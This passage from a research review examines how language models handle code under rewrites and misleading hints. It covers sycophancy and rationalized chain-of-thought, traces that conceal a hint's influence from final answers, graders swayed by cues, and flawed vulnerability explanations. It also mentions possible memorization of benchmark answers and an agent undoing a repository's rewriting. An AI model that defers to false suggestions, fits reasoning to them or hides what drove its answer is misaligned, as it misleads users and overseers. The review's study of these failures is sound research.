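GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points under both changes, far more than the smaller and older GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that this made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, which is its default, since all three models ran at their default settings. OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.2 to outline its steps when reasoning is off, but the benchmark's prompt forbids any extra output.

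The 99% score may also have been misleadingly high. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on new inputs to the same programs, so the gap between the two had disappeared. GPT-5.2 may have memorized answers from the public benchmark, which the original prompt helped to trigger. If so, the 23-point drop partly measures a failure to recall those answers instead of confusion caused by the edits.

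The same experiment allows a cleaner comparison for reasoning training, between Llama 3.1 8B and a version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The original Llama scored 37.9% and lost about 3 points under each change. The reasoning version scored 66.1% and lost between 4 and 5. Reasoning training greatly improved accuracy but only slightly reduced the share of the score lost, from about 9% to 7%.

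Code agents, which search a whole repository and edit its files over many steps, face a harder version of the problem. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 54 real software issues in the original repositories and in rewritten versions with the same behaviour. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each in two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools). Each agent attempted every issue 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. This design separates the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between runs.

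The losses were mostly small, and 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark had a statistically significant drop in the share of issues fixed. The largest average drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 on one benchmark, and three issues accounted for about two thirds of it. No model was consistently the most stable. Opus lost 1.8 points on the other benchmark with the same scaffold, and Qwen lost 0.2 points in one scaffold and 5.5 in the other.

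Even successful attempts became up to 22.9% more expensive. Some of the inserted dead code repeated keywords from the issue description, so it turned up in the agents' searches and distracted them from the relevant files. In one case, MiniMax found the rewriting in the project's history and undid it before fixing the issue.

### Do these gains carry over to security?

A model can answer a question about a program's output by following one path through the code, but a verdict of "safe" has to hold for every input an attacker might choose. In the earlier array function `lookup`, a model could correctly predict the results for the inputs 5, 255 and 256 and still miss the flaw, which appears only when the index is negative. To find it, the model has to search for a bad input, and tracing the code helps once it has a candidate.

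Accuracy on single inputs can also overstate how reliably a model can work out what a program does. When Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs, GPT-5.2 predicted 80% of the outputs correctly but got every tested input right for only 56% of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro got every tested input right for 97%. Even a perfect score covers only about ten inputs per program, none of them chosen by an attacker.

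Models did worse when programs behaved abnormally, which is when vulnerabilities often appear. When an input made the program fail, GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%. Mentioning errors in the prompt raised these rates to 81% and 98%. The models could often work out the failure but didn't check for it until the prompt mentioned errors. Naming a weakness class similarly improved many models' vulnerability diagnoses.

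*CodeCrash* includes an input prediction task, in which the model sees the output and must find an input that produces it. This is closer to the search for a bad input. Writing out steps before answering reduced the average accuracy loss caused by false hints from 20.0% to 11.6%, a smaller improvement than in output prediction. When models answered directly, plainly false comments slightly raised accuracy. This happened because many questions have several valid answers, and a comment dismissing part of the code could steer the model towards an easy one. A security reviewer who skipped a branch because of such a comment could miss a flaw.

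The output questions also include all the code needed to answer them. Many vulnerability benchmarks omit some of the code needed for a judgment, and a longer reasoning trace can't recover a check in code the model hasn't seen.

When scores are near 100%, a small drop can also reflect a substantial loss of ability, as with recall. The z scale from signal detection roughly corrects for this if question difficulty follows a bell curve. On that scale, the average losses in *TREAT* are about 0.55 standard deviations for DeepSeek-V3, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1, so R1's apparent tenfold advantage over V3 becomes modest. The estimate for R1 is imprecise because it rests on about four wrong answers before the changes and ten after. Qwen3-235B's loss to false comments looks even worse on this scale, at 1.4 standard deviations compared with 0.6 for V3.

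Harder tests of program meaning avoid this ceiling. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 models to work out a function's type, meaning the kinds of values it accepts and returns. A type describes the function for all inputs, so inferring it resembles a safety verdict more than predicting an output does. After the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the code with neutral labels, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 55.85% right.

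*TREAT* tested the same 26 models on predicting inputs and outputs and on detecting vulnerabilities. o4-mini had the best prediction score, 98.1%, but detected vulnerabilities with 56.3% accuracy. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on prediction and 67.3% on vulnerabilities, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.2% and 62.3%. Across all 26 models, the correlation between the two published scores is only about 0.09. Noise in the vulnerability scores probably lowers the correlation somewhat, but skill at tracing code is still a poor predictor of skill at finding flaws.

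That correlation concerns accuracy, so stability could still transfer to security judgments, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 was more stable than DeepSeek-V3 in both settings, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1% of its score here and two thirds of it when Lu and colleagues altered vulnerable programs. Transfer seems most likely when a misleading claim is about a specific operation, because a model can check the claim by following the code, just as it can check a false comment about a program's output. A general assurance that a file is safe gives the model no single path to trace.

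## Two accounts of what longer reasoning does with a suggested answer

False hints in a program made o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason for longer, but only o3-mini lost much accuracy. A longer trace can therefore mean that the model checked the hint and rejected it, or that it remained influenced by the hint. There are plausible arguments for both, and they lead to opposite predictions about whether more reasoning helps a model resist a wrong suggestion.

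Most of the evidence for choosing between the two accounts comes from exam questions, science questions and matters of opinion. Only one of the experiments below is specifically about code, and it tests models that grade code. None involves judging whether code is vulnerable.

### The checking argument and the accumulation argument

The checking argument has four premises:

1. A suggested answer implies facts that a reader could confirm or refute. "`lookup` is safe" implies that no index outside 0 to 255 reaches the array.
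2. Each written step gives the model a chance to work out one of those facts from the material itself.
3. If the suggestion is false, some of the facts will contradict it.
4. When the model finds a contradiction, it gives the contradiction more weight than the suggestion.

The accumulation argument starts from how language models produce text:

1. A model computes each word from all the text before it, including the suggestion.
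2. Mentioning an answer makes the model more likely to choose it. *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulated students asking for help, found that answers a student mentioned generally became more probable, however implausible they had been before.
3. The early steps are therefore more likely to favour the suggested answer than steps written without it.
4. Later steps depend on the early ones, and the final answer depends on all of them.

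A simple invented model shows where the arguments disagree. Let L be the log-odds that the final answer matches the suggestion. The suggestion gives L a starting value s. Each step then adds a push b towards the suggestion and a push e towards whatever the facts support. After n steps,

L = s + n(b − e) for a false suggestion, and L = s + n(b + e) for a true one.

The checking argument assumes that e is larger than b, and the accumulation argument assumes the reverse. With s = 1, and with 0.3 for the larger push and 0.1 for the smaller, the chance of agreeing with the suggestion is:

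| Steps | False suggestion, facts push harder | False suggestion, suggestion pushes harder | True suggestion, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 27% | 95% | 99% |

Under both arguments, agreement with true suggestions should rise as the reasoning budget grows, so only tests with false suggestions can distinguish them. If agreement stays flat, that wouldn't distinguish them either, because the model may have finished its check early, or it may have committed to the suggestion early and spent the remaining steps restating it.

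The values of b and e can vary by task. If a verdict depends on callers that the prompt leaves out, e is close to zero and extra steps can't refute a false claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) states the weak point of the checking argument: "More reasoning is not the same as checking." Its question is whether reasoning reduces agreement specifically where the model can verify the claim, which is the condition the first premise needs.

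### What counts as rationalization

Reasoning counts as rationalization only if the suggestion changed the answer and the written argument presents that answer as the result of an analysis that would not have reached it on its own.

Suppose a prompt claims that the vulnerable `lookup` contains no out-of-bounds read, and the model replies that the array access is safe because line 5 rejects invalid indexes. The reply is a rationalization if the model catches negative indexes when the prompt makes no claim, and an ordinary mistake if it misses them under every prompt. The text can be identical in both cases, so reading the reply is not enough to tell which it is.

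Using a hint can also be sensible. A prompt might state that every caller passes an index between 0 and 255. The model can't confirm this from the function alone, but it could reasonably answer that the code is safe as long as the statement is true. The verdict still comes partly from the prompt, but the model treats the hint as an assumption.

An explanation can also leave out the real cause of an answer without being a rationalization. If the prompt warns of a missing lower-bound check, the model may look at line 5 because of the warning, see that −1 passes the test and report the flaw without mentioning the warning. Its account of how it found the flaw is incomplete, but its argument about the code is sound. A model can also acknowledge the suggestion in its trace and then argue badly for it.

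### Three tests

One test is to reverse the suggestion. *FramingQA* (2026) does this for questions on law, medicine, finance and robotics, asking each question under some framings that name the correct answer and others that name a wrong one. A model that argues for whichever answer the prompt names can't be drawing its argument from the material alone. The test needs repeated runs because some answers flip by chance. It can show that the suggestion affected the answer, but not whether the written reasoning steps did.

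Removing sentences from the reasoning tests the steps themselves. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, stops a trace just before sentence k, lets the model finish it 20 times, and then does the same from just after the sentence. The importance of the sentence is

Imp(k) = share correct when continuing from before k − share correct when continuing from after k

If 14 of 20 continuations from before a sentence reach the right answer but only 3 of 20 from after it do, the sentence's importance is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A "sycophantic anchor" is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 in a trace where the user suggested a wrong answer. With 20 continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference can reach 0.16, so 0.5 is a safe threshold, but 0.1, which Duszenko also tries, is within sampling noise.

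The last test checks whether the trace mentions that the hint influenced the answer. Its results are harder to interpret, because the presence or absence of such a mention doesn't establish whether the argument is sound. For vulnerability verdicts, researchers can also compare the explanation with the known flaw.

### Written steps usually lowered agreement

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models about 6,000 questions, none of them about code. About half had a right answer and covered mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The rest had no right answer and covered topics such as moral dilemmas and social attitudes. Each prompt contained no suggestion, a suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is ...") or one from a Stanford professor. The suggested answer always differed from the one the model had chosen without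 a suggestion, and it was always wrong when the question had a right answer. The models either answered directly or had to think step by step first.

The table shows how often each model gave the suggested wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion:

| | User, direct answer | User, with steps | Professor, direct answer | Professor, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
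| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Five models agreed with the professor less often when they wrote out steps, some by a wide margin, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed more often. The split was the same on questions the models had originally got wrong, where Claude's agreement rose from 37% to 57%. Claude also did badly in a smaller test in which the user objected to its first answer and asked whether it was sure. Its accuracy on 100 questions fell from 88% to 60% with steps and from 81% to 75% without them.

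o3-mini is the only reasoning model of the six, and it reasons internally before it answers in both conditions. Its row therefore shows the effect of asking for visible steps on top of hidden ones. The experiment is good evidence about prompting standard models to write steps and weak evidence about trained reasoning.

Questions of opinion give a less favourable picture. Feng and colleagues publish counts of the agreements that written steps removed and of those they created:

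| | User: removed | User: created | Professor: removed | Professor: created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 624 | 86 | 1,161 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 315 | 278 | 932 | 103 |
| GPT-3.5 | 225 | 598 | 922 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 194 | 530 | 20 |
| o3-mini | 463 | 63 | 355 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 615 | 329 | 370 |

When the suggestion came from the user, reasoning steps created more agreements than they removed in three of the six models. The checking argument can explain this, because a matter of opinion has no fact to check against. It less easily explains why the steps sharply reduced deference to the professor on the same questions. Perhaps it is easy for a model that must answer immediately to copy the option an expert has just named, and writing almost anything first interrupts that.

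Lower agreement with the suggested answer also doesn't always mean a better answer. When Llama reasoned in steps, it moved to an option that was neither its original answer nor the suggested one in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% when it answered directly. Some of these moves corrected an earlier mistake, and others were new mistakes.

Feng and colleagues also examined traces from the three open models in which reasoning steps had removed the model's agreement with the suggested answer. In the most common kind, the model neither mentioned the suggestion nor gave the suggested option more attention than usual. So the steps seem to help mainly by leading the model to its own answer, and only sometimes by testing and rejecting the suggestion. This is a weaker form of checking than the argument describes, and it works only if the model can solve the problem.

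### How the remaining agreement looked on the page

When models wrote out steps but still agreed with the suggestion, the reason often did not appear in the text. Three doctoral students labelled 200 such traces, and GPT-4o then used their categories to label the rest.

On questions with a right answer, the most common fault was inconsistency, where the steps supported another answer, or none, but the conclusion was still the suggested one. Other traces contained wrong calculations, invented facts or overlooked conditions. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of real numbers with x + y = 2 and x⁵ + y⁵ = 82, and add up their squares. The right answer is 12, but the user suggested 12.5. Qwen2.5 made several algebra mistakes, concluded that x and y were both 1, calculated a total of 2, and then answered 12.5.

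On questions of opinion, the most common fault was one-sidedness. For example, a user asked whether a novelist who felt guilty about enjoying writing torture scenes should stop, and suggested that he should. Qwen2.5 listed ethical, psychological and professional concerns, nearly all of which favoured stopping, and barely mentioned that the scenes were crucial to the book. Every item on such a list can be reasonable, so the fault is hard to spot without seeing the list the model would have written if the user had suggested the opposite.

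Traces written with and without a suggested answer barely differed in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone. A reviewer who trusts a vulnerability report because its style seems careful would be relying on features that didn't reveal agreement with the suggestion here.

These labels are evidence of rationalization but don't prove it in each case, because small models also make algebra mistakes when no answer is suggested. The evidence is strongest where the argument contradicts the conclusion and the conclusion matches the answer suggested in the prompt.

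### When the commitment forms

If a model settles on the suggested answer before it writes anything, its reasoning steps can only justify that answer. Feng and colleagues tested this in the three open models with a method called the tuned lens, which translates a model's internal activations partway through a trace into the answer it is leaning towards. Before the first word of the trace, a suggestion already made the models lean towards the suggested answer, and the instruction to think step by step reduced that lean. During the trace, the lean grew in cases that ended in agreement with the suggestion and faded in cases that the reasoning corrected. Sorting traces by their final answer guarantees some of that difference, but the changes show that the outcome was often still open when the reasoning began.

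Duszenko reached a similar conclusion with four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its outputs, and the fourth was Falcon-H1R. The questions came from a school science test, and a question was included only if the model answered it correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. A wrong suggestion alone rarely changed the answers, so the prompts used a five-turn conversation in which the user expressed doubts or described a personal stake. In one conversation, a tsunami had destroyed the user's grandmother's village, and the user suggested "tidal waves and sedimentation" as the events typical of plate boundaries. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it cited the destroyed village as a reason to lean towards the user's option.

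Duszenko then trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would commit to the user's answer. The classifiers were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko takes this to rule out a decision fixed by the prompt. That is a little too strong, since 68% is well above chance and a simple classifier can miss information that is present in the activations. The results do support the view that the commitment forms largely during generation.

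However, the commitment forms early. In the Llama-based model, which Duszenko examined most closely, anchors clustered 5% to 15% of the way into the trace. Most of the reasoning in those cases came after the commitment, as the accumulation argument predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the anchor sentences into six types. The largest, at 41%, was plausible-sounding but incorrect reasoning for the user's answer. In another 22%, the reasoning model treated the suggestion as a constraint to satisfy instead of a claim to test.

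Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 traces, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The importances along one trace add up to the accuracy before the first sentence minus the accuracy after the last, which can't exceed 1. At most about 140 of the traces contained a strong anchor, so accuracy would have to fall sharply and recover around ten times in each of them. The count may therefore rest on a different calculation. The early clustering depends on the same labels, so it also warrants some caution.

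Replacing the whole reasoning trace gives more direct evidence that the steps affect the answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) reports tests of five commercial and open reasoning models on questions about images, using only the questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. When a trace written under pressure was replaced with the model's own earlier trace, 79.2% of the wrong answers on a mathematics dataset became correct. The earlier trace had led to the right answer and may well have stated it, so the models could have copied some of the corrected answers.

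The accumulation argument implies that a model's own correct reasoning, once in the context, should protect its answer in the same way that a suggestion threatens it. Islam and colleagues' results support this for only some models. Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer 37% of the time when the user's objection came with the question, but 11% when it came after the model had answered. The same change in timing raised the rate from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 17% to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash.

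### Prior belief affects the steps and their use

A suggestion is one source of bias in a trace. The model's own first guess is another. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process in two:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

A model's prior belief about the answer can distort both which reasoning steps it writes and how much its final answer depends on them. Wan and colleagues estimated this belief from the probabilities that Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B gave to each option before any reasoning. The questions covered common sense, social situations, general knowledge and arithmetic, but not code.

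Belief affected both stages. The most detailed analysis covered Mistral on common-sense questions. In the first stage, strong beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning that explained the favoured option and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. This reasoning was also more likely to end at the original guess, whether or not that guess was correct. In the second stage, the quality of the reasoning had less effect on the answer when the belief was strong.

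The second effect is clearest when one model is given another's reasoning. Wan and colleagues gave OLMo2 reasoning by Mistral that supported a different answer from OLMo2's own first guess. OLMo2 followed the reasoning in 78% of cases when its belief in that guess was weak, but in only 50% when it was strong. A model may therefore not use a good argument even when it is given one.

Confidence in a correct answer can also make a model less likely to adopt a false suggestion. In Feng and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5, when reasoning in steps, followed the professor's suggestion on 21% of questions it had originally answered correctly and 41% of those it had got wrong. This effect may be weaker or absent in vulnerability detection, because many models can barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones and so seldom start with a confident correct answer.

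Reasoning steps helped most where a model could compute the answer. They raised OLMo2's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 24% to 53%, while Mistral's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 71% to 69%. However, all three models reasoned in a single pass. A trained reasoning model that goes back over its own steps may revise a bad first guess more often.

### Whether the trace mentions the hint

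*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, disclosed a hint's influence on their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, none of them a code review, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential when the answer changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a second method began by searching for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes".

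| Hint | Disclosure, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

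The expert row is the most relevant to framing. Nearly every trace mentioned the expert, but in almost half of them Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify the reasoning as relying on the expert. Many of those traces presumably cited the expert's opinion and then argued for the same answer on other grounds. This could be rationalization or an independent check, but rationalization seems more likely because the hint was designed to be wrong and the model had chosen a different answer without it.

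Models disclosed where their answer came from between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. Neither model size (R² = 0.07) nor the length of the reasoning explained much of the variation. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and disclosed 57% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B had a median of 951 tokens and disclosed 85% of the time.

According to Young, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also found that traces without disclosure tended to be longer. Young reports a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria broader, so the difference is not good evidence of progress.

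A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A developer who sees only the final explanation of a security verdict may therefore have no sign that a contributor's note influenced it, even when the model discussed the note at length in its hidden reasoning.

### Models that grade text and code

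Models that grade other models' work face a similar problem to models that review code, since they must judge fixed material while ignoring the cues around it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off. The grader chose the better of two responses, mostly to chat, safety and reasoning questions. The table shows how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model's choices were when a cue changed:

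| Cue | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| "90% of people" prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Named source, such as a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about volunteering | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding added to the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made the grader change its choices less often under every cue. Without reasoning, the majority cue changed 13.4% of choices and the irrelevant sentence changed 10.8%, a difference of 2.6 points. With reasoning, they changed 8.2% and 6.2%, a difference of 2.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore looks like fewer arbitrary changes, which is useful to anyone who relies on the verdict but is weak evidence that the model examined the majority's claim and rejected it.

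Other graders gained less from reasoning. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presented wrong answers as the majority view. Reasoning models resisted better than standard ones on factual questions, but not on questions of human preference, where even DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell drastically. In their traces, the models began with an independent evaluation, then encountered the majority view and gradually changed their grading criteria to match it. One would expect this difference between factual and preference questions if reasoning helps where the grader has something to check.

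Models that reason well can still be misled by a false suggestion when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong answers to probability problems, some with a justification written by a model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the plain problems but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer was justified. A false note about a particular line of code, like the ones Liu and Gao used, is also a suggestion that comes with an argument.

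*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports the experiment on code. Graders chose between a good and a bad candidate, which could be programs, repairs or sets of tests, while a short note favoured one of them without changing the code. Notes that praised the good candidate raised accuracy, and notes that praised the bad one often lowered it substantially, which is the reversal test applied to code. A GPT-based grader's accuracy in judging tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the note mentioned rich formatting and engaging trivia.

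Zhao and colleagues prompted these graders to write their own solution before comparing the candidates, so the graders had an independent answer to check against, but the notes still changed their choices. One of the effective notes was only a statement that a candidate came with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers compared prompts but did not test the same grader with its reasoning switched on and off. Their two open models were also small, at 3 and 4 billion parameters. Choosing the better of two programs is easier in one respect than judging a single function, because the grader can look for the difference between the programs.

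## Whether explanations of vulnerabilities are found in the code or fitted to the verdict

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a vulnerability, as well as its verdict, against the developers' fix, which shows what was wrong. A model that flags the right function for the wrong reason may have guessed, misread the code or taken its verdict from the prompt. Existing checks are good at finding wrong explanations but much weaker at telling which of these causes produced them.

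### One path or every path

To argue that code is vulnerable, a model needs only one path from an attacker's input to a failure, whereas a verdict of "safe" has to hold for every input.

In the original `lookup`, an index of −1 provides that path. In the patched version, line 5 rejects −1, so the same explanation fails. A model that assumes there is a bug can still produce an explanation by leaving out that check or misreading its condition. It can also switch to a complaint that is true but isn't an out-of-bounds read, for example that callers can't tell the error code −1 from a stored value of −1.

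Longer functions give a model more chances to report a vulnerability that isn't there. Suppose a safe function has ten operations that could fail, and a model wrongly flags each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 operations, the chance is about 64%.

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg et al., 2026) found this pattern in real code. One agent lists suspicious statements in a function, and a second agent running the same model investigates each suspicion and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. On 200 patched functions from PrimeVul, Claude Sonnet 5.5 confirmed only 17% of its 1,220 suspicions, but 37% of the functions had at least one confirmed suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed 28% of its suspicions, and 52% of the functions had at least one.

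Missing context makes such claims harder to refute. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) notes that the danger often depends on the function's callers. A model that sees only the function can assume a careless caller, and nothing in the prompt contradicts that assumption. *VulAgent* (2025) describes a safe function in the networking library libevent for which another detection system, VulTrial, reported five vulnerabilities. A reviewer found all five to be false.

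However, the asymmetry applies to proof. A plausible argument for safety can be just as easy to produce as one for a bug, since the model can produce it by citing a check and describing it as sufficient. *Security Is Relative* (2026) examined 60 vulnerable functions that its detector, Phoenix, had missed. In 44 of them, the model had confidently concluded that the code met a written safety specification, and in about 15 of those it had examined the boundary checks only superficially.

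The asymmetry should also matter most for vague presuppositions. Liu and Gao's false alarms pointed the model to the line that refuted them, but "This function has a bug" lets the model choose any line.

### Overlooking the guard

Patches often leave the dangerous operation in place and add a check in front of it. In 113 of the 200 pairs that Pinzger and colleagues studied, the patch changed none of the exploitable statements, and 58 patches only inserted code. The same risky memory copy can therefore appear in both versions, and a model that recognizes it can explain everything correctly except the added check.

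Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for this mistake in the 181 false alarms they identified on patched files under the neutral prompt. In 40% of them, the model had missed a bounds check or a step that cleaned the input. GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged a file despite a project-specific macro that checked the bounds. Another 39% contained factual errors about what the code does. Claude Opus 4.5 reported an integer overflow in the image library ImageMagick, in this expression:

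```c
(MagickSizeType) width*height
```

The model assumed that the multiplication happens before the conversion to a 64-bit type. In C the conversion comes first, so the overflow it described does not occur. None of the prompts in these cases suggested a bug, so models write convincing explanations of nonexistent flaws even without being led to.

When Opus 5.5 flagged a patched function as vulnerable, it more often described a problem other than the repaired flaw. Pinzger and colleagues used a lenient scoring rule that counts a patched function as wrongly flagged only if an explanation describes the vulnerability that the patch fixed. Under that rule, Opus 5.5 judged 75.5% of the pairs of vulnerable and patched functions correctly. It therefore described the old flaw in at most 24.5% of the patched functions, which is less than half of those it flagged. The other problems it described could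 be invented, or they could be real bugs that nobody had catalogued.

An explanation that doesn't match the known flaw can still be right about the code. Of 97 "false positives" in *Security Is Relative*, 17 pointed to genuine security concerns. In the emulator QEMU, the model reported that the fixed code failed to detect a buffer that was too short, and a developer had left a note in that code that the check was still needed. In gpac, the patch enlarged one buffer but introduced a new overflow.

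### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

Lu and colleagues tested the models' explanations on real vulnerabilities as well as on the synthetic programs they edited. GPT-5 compiled a reference account of each flaw from the CVE description, the fix and developer discussions, and the researchers reviewed the accounts in which GPT-5 had low confidence. GPT-5 then judged whether each model's explanation matched the reference. The ten models gave 4,560 answers on vulnerable and patched code under two prompts.

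Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong root cause. GPT-5's misjudgments explain little of this. If the error rates found in the manual check of its judgments apply here, correcting for them lowers the share to about 29%.

Guessing could explain much more, because only 53% of all verdicts were correct. A model that guesses will be right about half the time and then has to give some reason. Llama 3.1 8B is an extreme case. Under the basic prompt, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the real cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct detections had the wrong explanation.

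Under the basic prompt, 39 of the reasoning model Grok 4's 128 correct verdicts (30.5%) came with the wrong cause. The share for all ten models under that prompt was 34.6%, and a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 128. Lu and colleagues don't give this share for the other reasoning models, but they report that Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% for verdicts alone and only 29% to 50% when the cause also had to be right. Every model, with or without reasoning, explained both halves of a pair correctly in fewer than 30% of cases.

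Lu and colleagues also sorted the 2,846 faulty explanations into 12 types of error, again using GPT-5. One of the most common was the "fallacy of incomplete evidence", in which the model cites facts that support its conclusion and leaves out those that would refute it, such as a check already in the code. DeepSeek-V3 made this error 109 times. Misreading the code's logic was also common, but inventing variables or function calls was less so. The typical faulty explanation is therefore a selective or mistaken reading of real code.

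The error type describes only the text, so it can't show whether a model disregarded the guard to support its verdict or failed to detect it.

Naming the weakness class in the prompt reduced these errors, as it had reduced the losses on edited code. The share of correct verdicts with the wrong cause fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. This counts against a simple claim that cues make models invent reasons. The improvement was uneven, though. These are the shares of all answers, whether or not the verdict was correct, whose explanation was wrong:

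| | Basic prompt | Class named |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 63.7% | 57.7% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Improper restriction of memory operations | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Integer overflow | 55.8% | 55.8% |

A cue that names a null pointer dereference gives the model much of the answer, since the model then only has to find the pointer. With an out-of-bounds write, the model still has to work out which buffer overflows and why the existing checks fail, and the cue barely helped. The cue seems to have supplied part of the explanation more than it improved the analysis.

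### Explanations that survived a denial

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the explanation a model gave each time it flagged a vulnerable file. Two researchers independently compared each explanation with the actual patch and labelled it correct, incorrect or too generic to judge. Under the neutral prompt, 46.0% of Opus 4.5's explanations were incorrect. The share was above half for every other model and highest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 71.0%.

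When the prompt firmly denied the flaw, models flagged fewer files but explained the remaining ones better. The share of correct explanations rose from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying these shares by each model's recall shows which detections disappeared:

| Per 100 vulnerable files | Flagged | With the real flaw | With another or no specific flaw |
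|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, neutral | 95.7 | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Opus 4.5, strong denial | 88.8 | 54.6 | 34.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 97.4 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5, strong denial | 75.5 | 44.2 | 31.3 |

Sonnet's recall fell by 22 points, but the number of files in which it identified the real flaw did not fall. The net loss was entirely in detections with poor explanations.

A threshold shift can produce this pattern without any change in how the model reads code. If a file's suspicion score is high when the model identifies the real flaw, but just above the threshold when its explanation is vague, then raising the threshold removes the vague explanations first. The explanations that remain under the denial are therefore better on average.

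But a higher threshold alone can't create new correct explanations, and both models gave about three more per 100 files. The increase is small enough to be noise, or it could come from the wording, because the denial named the type of flaw. "This code contains no SQL injection" directs the model to a specific flaw, much as naming the class did for Lu and colleagues.

The protection had limits, since GPT-4o-mini flagged only nine of the 247 vulnerable files under the denial. Eight of its nine explanations were correct, but it missed the real flaw in the other 239 files. When a model flags so few files, a high share of correct explanations is little evidence of how well it detects vulnerabilities.

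### Nine verdicts that changed

Shahriar and colleagues came closest to observing an explanation change with the framing. They looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 judged safe under the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name but vulnerable under the security engineer's name. Two of the new explanations identified the real flaw, two were partly right and five were wrong.

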